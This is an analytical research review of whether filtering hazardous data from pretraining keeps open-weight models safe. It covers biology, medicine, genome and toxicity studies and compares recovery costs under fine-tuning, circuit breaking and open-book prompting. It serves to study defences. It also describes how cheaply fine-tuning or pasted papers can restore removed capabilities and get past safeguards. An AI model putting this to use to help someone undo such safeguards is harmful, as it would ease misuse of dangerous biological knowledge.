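The protein study estimates that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would also cost less than $100. It puts one of EleutherAI's fine-tuning runs at close to 10 hours on an H200, or about $50 at $5 an hour. By the usual formula, training 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is also roughly 10 hours on an H100 at the efficiency assumed for the protein models. The estimate assumes that the attacker has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model, and that 10,000 steps are enough. EleutherAI describes its models as resisting up to that point, so full recovery might take somewhat longer.

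At $50 for 10,000 fine-tuning steps, a safeguard that fails after 100 steps costs 50 cents to remove. A filter that holds for all 10,000 steps is a hundred times as resistant, but $50 would deter very few people who already had the data and the skill. Filtering is therefore both orders of magnitude more resistant than such a safeguard and cheap to undo. The ratio helps a developer choose between safeguards, while the absolute cost matters more in deciding whether to release a model. Even if the cost rose another hundredfold, to $5,000, many organisations could still afford it.

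### Whether larger models are harder to restore

The protein study found that larger models need a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for language models relearning medicine. They used about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, so a model ten times as large trained on ten times as much text, whereas every protein model trained on 315 billion tokens.

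*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used nearly the same medical set-up as Rathi and Radford and published token counts, which makes the two designs easier to compare. For the protein models, the counts below are inferred from the tests immediately before and after each model recovered its viral loss.

| | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens to recover | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text | 113 million | 2.3 billion | 0.13 million | 0.006% |
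| Medical text | 1.03 billion | 21 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Viral proteins | 150 million | 315 billion | 260–390 million | 0.08–0.12% |
| Viral proteins | 650 million | 315 billion | 920–1,050 million | 0.29–0.33% |
| Viral proteins | 3 billion | 315 billion | 790–1,310 million | 0.25–0.42% |

As the protein models grew twentyfold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, their recovery tokens increased by a factor of two to five. Because the pretraining budget was fixed, recovery tokens also rose as a share of it. If the budget had grown twentyfold too, and the recovery tokens had stayed as they are in the table, that share would have fallen to between a tenth and a quarter of its starting value. The two findings can therefore both be correct for their own training budgets.

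The budgets don't fully explain the difference, because the number of recovery tokens itself rose for proteins and fell slightly for medicine. The protein researchers had expected larger models to need fewer tokens. Their larger models did improve faster with each step, but they started further behind the unfiltered model and took longer to catch up. The gap may be easier to close for medical text. The protein trend is also less certain for the two largest models, whose ranges overlap. Training one family of models under both kinds of budget would separate these explanations.

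The compute needed for recovery rises with model size in both cases, because each token takes more operations in a larger model. In the medical example, the larger model needs about a quarter fewer tokens to recover but nine times as many operations per token, so it needs about seven times the compute. The starting amount is very small, though, since by the usual formula, restoring the billion-parameter model to the unfiltered model's loss takes about two seconds on an H100.

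That figure probably overstates how easily medical knowledge comes back. Researchers fine-tune the filtered model on PubMed articles and compare its PubMed loss with that of an unfiltered model without that fine-tuning. Some of the improvement may come from learning the style of the articles. Fine-tuning both models on the same text would be a fairer comparison.

### Training against the subject

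Glarou and Jaggi filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens in their corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents.

For the billion-parameter model, this raised the number of tokens needed for recovery about 20-fold, from 0.10 million with filtering alone to 2.09 million. At 113 million parameters, it rose only threefold. Loss on general text hardly changed, though the larger model did somewhat worse on biology questions than with filtering alone. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is 0.010% of the larger model's pretraining text, and training on them takes under a minute of H100 time.

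The same experiments included token filtering. At a billion parameters, undoing it took 2.2 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering. Rathi and Radford had found a ratio of about nine at 1.8 billion parameters. The studies differ in model size and in how much they filtered, so the advantage of token filtering may depend heavily on such choices.

One variant of the method shows again that a model's loss before fine-tuning can be a misleading measure of how hard the capability is to recover. Training software keeps running averages of past adjustments to a model's parameters. When ordinary and opposing steps shared these averages, the smallest model's medical loss rose by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when each kind of step had its own. Yet recovery took 1.62 times as many tokens as with filtering alone when the averages were shared, and 1.66 times as many when they were separate. Almost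 all the extra loss disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps.

### Genome models

Evo 2 is a model of DNA sequences whose developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on some of these viruses and tested it on others. The capability returned easily for close relatives of the fine-tuning viruses but not much further. When they held out one species from a genus, a group of closely related species, the model's perplexity on that species fell to the level of harmless DNA within 50 steps. When they held out a whole genus, perplexity fell by about 20% in one experiment and did not change significantly in the other.

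Fine-tuning also raised the model's correlation with measured mutation effects from 0.034 to 0.164, using 28.9 H100-hours. That brought it near the level of ESM-2, which had no such filter. Wei and colleagues then fitted a linear predictor to the model's internal activity without changing the model's parameters. It predicted mutation effects about as well as a model trained without filtering, which suggests that the filtered model contained some useful information that its ordinary output did not show. But the predictor also learned from laboratory measurements, so its accuracy did not come only from information already in the model.

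In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same version of Evo 2 on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans. Median perplexity on those genomes fell from 3.84 to 2.16. On 12 held-out genomes it fell only from 3.83 to 3.55, which was not significantly different, statistically, from the 3.73 reached by a control model fine-tuned on viruses of bacteria. At predicting which mutations help a virus escape antibodies, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, compared with 0.5 for chance and 0.8 for a specialised tool. Black and colleagues had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model could read at once, which may have worsened its results.

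The recovery is partial at most, and without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can say what fraction of the lost ability came back. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, concludes from the two studies that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them when the data and the model are both public. The protein results, which include unfiltered twins, support that conclusion more strongly.

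### Why toxic text behaves differently

Filtering toxic text can make a model harder to control. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising toxicity.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how toxic training data affects later safety measures. The researchers trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. More 4chan text made the models more toxic, but it also made toxicity easier to detect in their internal activity. When the researchers steered that activity away from toxicity, models that had seen a moderate amount of toxic text ended up less toxic than those that had seen none. They argue that a model with few toxic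 examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so steering is less precise and does more damage.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmfulness and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of them. They then gave each model safety training, fine-tuned it on school mathematics and sent it harmful requests. The model trained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of the requests, and the one trained only on the safest pages complied with 43.8%. Adding harmful pages rewritten to explain their risks brought the rate down to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and moral lessons to 20.0%.

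EleutherAI also found that variants of a filtered model from that study did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. To reconcile such results with its own, it hypothesises that filtering works for facts ("knowledge") but not for behaviour ("propensity").

One reason to expect this difference is that fine-tuning text has to supply the missing facts, or enough evidence to infer them, whereas a few examples of a behaviour may be enough to restore a tendency because the model already has the words and skills involved. The studies don't test this hypothesis cleanly, since they differ in their models, filters and measures as well as in what they removed. A compliance test counts a willing answer as a failure even if its content is wrong, so a model without biological knowledge could look unsafe on Maini and colleagues' measure and safe on EleutherAI's. A developer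 could separate willingness from knowledge by filtering hazardous facts and toxic text from the same corpus in separate runs, fine-tuning the resulting models, and scoring both their willingness to answer and the accuracy of their answers.

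## Whether the model can use the knowledge when it is supplied

Fine-tuning puts missing knowledge into a model's parameters. A user can also supply it in the prompt, by pasting in a document or letting the model search the web. A training filter cannot prevent this, so its protection depends partly on how well a model can use material about a subject it was not trained on.

Researchers can test this with three kinds of prompt, and a high score means something different for each:

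| The prompt contains | Lock-picking example | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Solved questions about other facts | Sixteen exam questions with answers | The model already had the knowledge, or could guess well once it understood the task |
| A passage that contains the answer | The page of a manual that names the right tool | The model can read about the subject |
| Scattered facts from which the answer follows | Notes on pins, springs and tension, but no instructions | The model can reason about the subject |

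If the model scores high after seeing solved example questions, that counts against the filter, since the examples don't contain the answers to the test questions. A high score when the model is given the passage containing the answers shows almost nothing about what the filter removed. If the model succeeds when given scattered facts, removing explicit instructions protects less than a test without those facts suggests.

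Circuit breaking had beaten filtering in EleutherAI's test with solved questions as examples, but the filtered models resisted the examples best under cloze scoring. The examples therefore probably helped mainly with choosing between lettered options. Applying circuit breaking to the filtered models made them resistant to the examples under lettered options too.

### The open-book test

For the second kind of test, EleutherAI used the 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written from paper abstracts. Claude was told to write questions that experts could answer from memory, that other people would find hard, and that anyone could answer easily with the abstract. The models saw only the question in the closed-book version and both the question and the abstract in the open-book version.

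The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training, made them much worse at answering even with the abstract. Filtering leaves a model's ability to read intact, while circuit breaking also impairs its use of hazardous text in the prompt.

No defence worked when EleutherAI combined fine-tuning with the open-book test. Only circuit breaking had stopped the model from using the supplied abstract, and fine-tuning undoes it. Anyone who can download the model and find the right paper can therefore get past both data filtering and circuit breaking.

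The open-book test shows that filtered models can still read biology. It doesn't show that a document makes them as useful to an attacker as an unfiltered model would be, because Claude had to write questions that a non-expert could answer from the abstract. A user who had the abstract could answer them without the model.

### The argument from search tools

Critics of filtering often argue that search tools make it pointless. Wei's point that models can increasingly look things up is a milder version. In full, the argument runs:

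1. The dangerous knowledge is in documents that a model can find.
2. A filtered model can use those documents about as well as an unfiltered one.
3. The developer therefore needs another safeguard, such as training the model to decline or monitoring what it does.
4. A safeguard good enough to stop a model from using dangerous documents would also stop an unfiltered model from passing on what it remembers.
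5. Filtering therefore adds nothing.

The first premise is true of much published science, but less so of unpublished details and practical know-how. The open-book test supports the second premise only for cases where the model is given a single passage that states the answer.

The fourth premise holds only if the other safeguard always works and nobody can remove it. Users can remove it from an open-weight model. For a hosted model, EleutherAI expects input classifiers to stop many attacks but not all, and what the model knows matters whenever an attack gets through. So the argument shows that filtering is not enough by itself, which EleutherAI accepts, but it does not show that filtering adds no protection.

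### Three replies, and agents that do their own research

EleutherAI replies that a person could use the same search tool directly, so a model that merely looks things up offers little extra help. This argument is convincing when one abstract answers the question, but weaker for an agent, a model that plans and carries out a long task with tools, because an agent can read far more than its user could and explain what it finds. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, reports that OpenAI's model can research open historical problems from start to finish and form its own hypotheses. Claude Opus 4's advantage over the internet alone in Anthropic's planning trial also suggests that a model can add to what its user could find by searching, although the trial cannot show how much of that advantage came from stored knowledge.

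Another reply is that some knowledge is hard to find, or hard to use without background. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) ran an extreme test of this in *Introducing talkie*. They trained models on English text from before 1931, gave them a few Python functions as examples, and asked them to write new ones. Each model had 100 attempts per problem. The models trained on the old text did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, and their only correct programs were single simple lines or small changes to the examples. One model turned an encoding function into a decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

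Examples in the prompt did little to make up for a subject missing from the training data, though results improved slowly with scale. But a hazard filter leaves much more background than a 1930 cutoff does, since the developer wants the model to know ordinary biology. An agent can also look up the background it lacks, in which case the filter only slows it down.

Checking the result may remain an obstacle for longer. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, finds that current models do best on problems where someone can clearly prove or disprove a solution. An agent can test a program by running it, but it needs a laboratory to test a biological procedure.

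The third reply is that a developer can restrict access to sensitive documents. EleutherAI suggests that a company hosting a filtered model could connect it to specialist databases only for trusted users. The model's ability to use supplied knowledge would then be an advantage, because a vaccine researcher could get the missing material while the public could not. Breen lists digitised, accessible sources as one of the conditions that help models do well, so keeping documents out of reach should hinder an agent.

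However, the developer controls only its own databases and search tool. It cannot withdraw papers from the public web or stop users from pasting them in, and it has no control over what people connect to an open-weight model. Restriction works best for material that was never public, but search was already less of a threat for that material.

### Inferring what the filter removed

A model might also work out a removed fact from what remains in its training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between real cities and five places identified only by labels such as "City 50337". Every real city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the labelled place, and no single example gave the answer away. The model could then often say that City 50337 was Paris, or name its country and typical food, without being given the distances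 again.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. Both were unreliable, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the simple mathematical functions in another task. The set-up also made inference easier than it would be after filtering. The training data had 5,045 examples about each place, all under one label, and the model already had good knowledge of the city it had to identify. Clues to a removed fact would be scattered among trillions of tokens without a common label.

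Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt, a setup close to the scattered-facts test. GPT-3.5 essentially failed on three of the five tasks. But the researchers did not let it reason in writing before answering, and GPT-4 did better in preliminary trials. Models that reason at length would probably do much better.

*Connecting the Dots* added clues to a finished model. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, instead removed a skill's examples from training. In one experiment, they trained chess models only on games with no checks (attacks on the king), then tested them on positions with a check. The models' top choice among the legal replies was the move actually played in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models with normal training.

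Yet these models had not fully learned the rule that a player must answer a check. In a related experiment, a model read games with checks but was never trained to predict the replies. It put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. It had learned from general chess knowledge which replies were good, but not that it had to reply. Given the list of legal moves, it would choose among them almost as well as a normal model. Similarly, a filtered biology model could need only one missing step from a document.

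The same experiments allow a rough comparison between inference and leakage. Let f be the share of a skill's training examples that remains. At equal progress on other text, the odds that a chess model gives to a legal reply, relative to one that leaves the king under attack, are approximately

odds(f) = f × odds(all examples) + (1 − f) × odds(no examples)

Early in training, a model with no examples had about 13% of a normal model's odds. This later fell to about 1.5% because the normal model improved faster. At that stage, keeping a tenth of the examples gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.015, or about 11% of the normal odds, so examples that a filter misses would matter much more than anything the model infers from other text. The formula also worked for 7-billion-parameter models learning countries' capitals, but it fitted several other skills poorly without adjustment.

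A model can still keep a useful part of a skill when related text stays in its corpus. Marosi and Antal removed 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust from a 7-billion-parameter model's corpus. On 212 programming tasks, 18% of its Rust code compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. The remaining 3% of documents explains some of the filtered model's ability, but knowledge of other programming languages probably helped too. A virology filter that keeps the rest of biology is closer to this case than to the 1930 model learning Python.

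Facts can also imply each other. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) treats a fact as truly removed only if it lies outside the *deductive closure* of the remaining facts, which is everything that follows from them under given rules. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model seems to have forgotten that the company Oxford Properties owns a building in Toronto, but it still has some knowledge that Oxford owns a second company and that the second company owns the building.

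Both papers study models made to forget information after training, but the same logic applies to filtering a corpus. A developer might have to remove harmless supporting facts, which would damage the retain domain. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) presents a method of searching for such facts and tests it on relationships between characters in novels. Tracing how thousands of biology papers support one laboratory step is harder.

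Some removed knowledge follows less directly from other facts. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article drawing on a report in *Nature*, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations that later led to quantum theory and a thought experiment that helped Einstein reach general relativity. The model mostly failed, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of photons.

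*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models can deduce consequences from premises but cannot make the leap to new ones. Small historical models are weak evidence for such a limit, and frontier models have since done much more. Humphries recounts that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. A hazard filter also removes techniques that people have already worked out, and reconstructing one may take a much smaller leap than devising a new theory of gravity.

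A model trained on filtered data may know a removed fact only because the filter missed a document. Levine and colleagues found that their 1930 model knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany, which it must have learned from later text left in the corpus by mistake. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that has passed a filter. Invented facts would give a cleaner test, because a developer could add clues to a corpus knowing that it doesn't contain the answer.

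### From a small proxy to a capable target

If a small model succeeds on an open-book test, a larger one probably will too. For example, if a filtered 7-billion-parameter model can find an answer in an abstract, a far more capable model with the same filter almost certainly can. A small model's failure is much weaker evidence about a larger model, because the ability to combine clues improves with scale. A developer who saw a small filtered model fail with scattered facts would therefore have little reason to expect the target model to fail.

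The test also leaves out most of what an agent does. EleutherAI chose the right abstract for each question, so its models did not have to search for papers, judge which were reliable or reconcile several of them. Those abilities depend heavily on training that small proxy models usually lack.

A more informative design would give a matched pair of models prompts of increasing difficulty. Suppose the unfiltered and filtered models score 70% and 30% closed-book, 90% each with the full answer in the prompt, and 75% and 50% with the relevant facts scattered through the prompt. The filter's effect would disappear when the prompt contains the answer, but a 25-point gap would remain when the models have to work it out from the facts.

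Part of that gap could come from answers the unfiltered model remembers. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over long documents, handles a similar problem by testing three models on every question without the documents and dropping any question that at least two of them get right. A developer could likewise drop the questions that the unfiltered model answers correctly closed-book. A gap on the remaining questions would mostly reflect lost background knowledge, the effect of filtering that a search tool is least likely to undo. Repeating the comparison at several model sizes would show whether the gap closes as models improve, though even the largest affordable proxy would be far less capable than a frontier agent.
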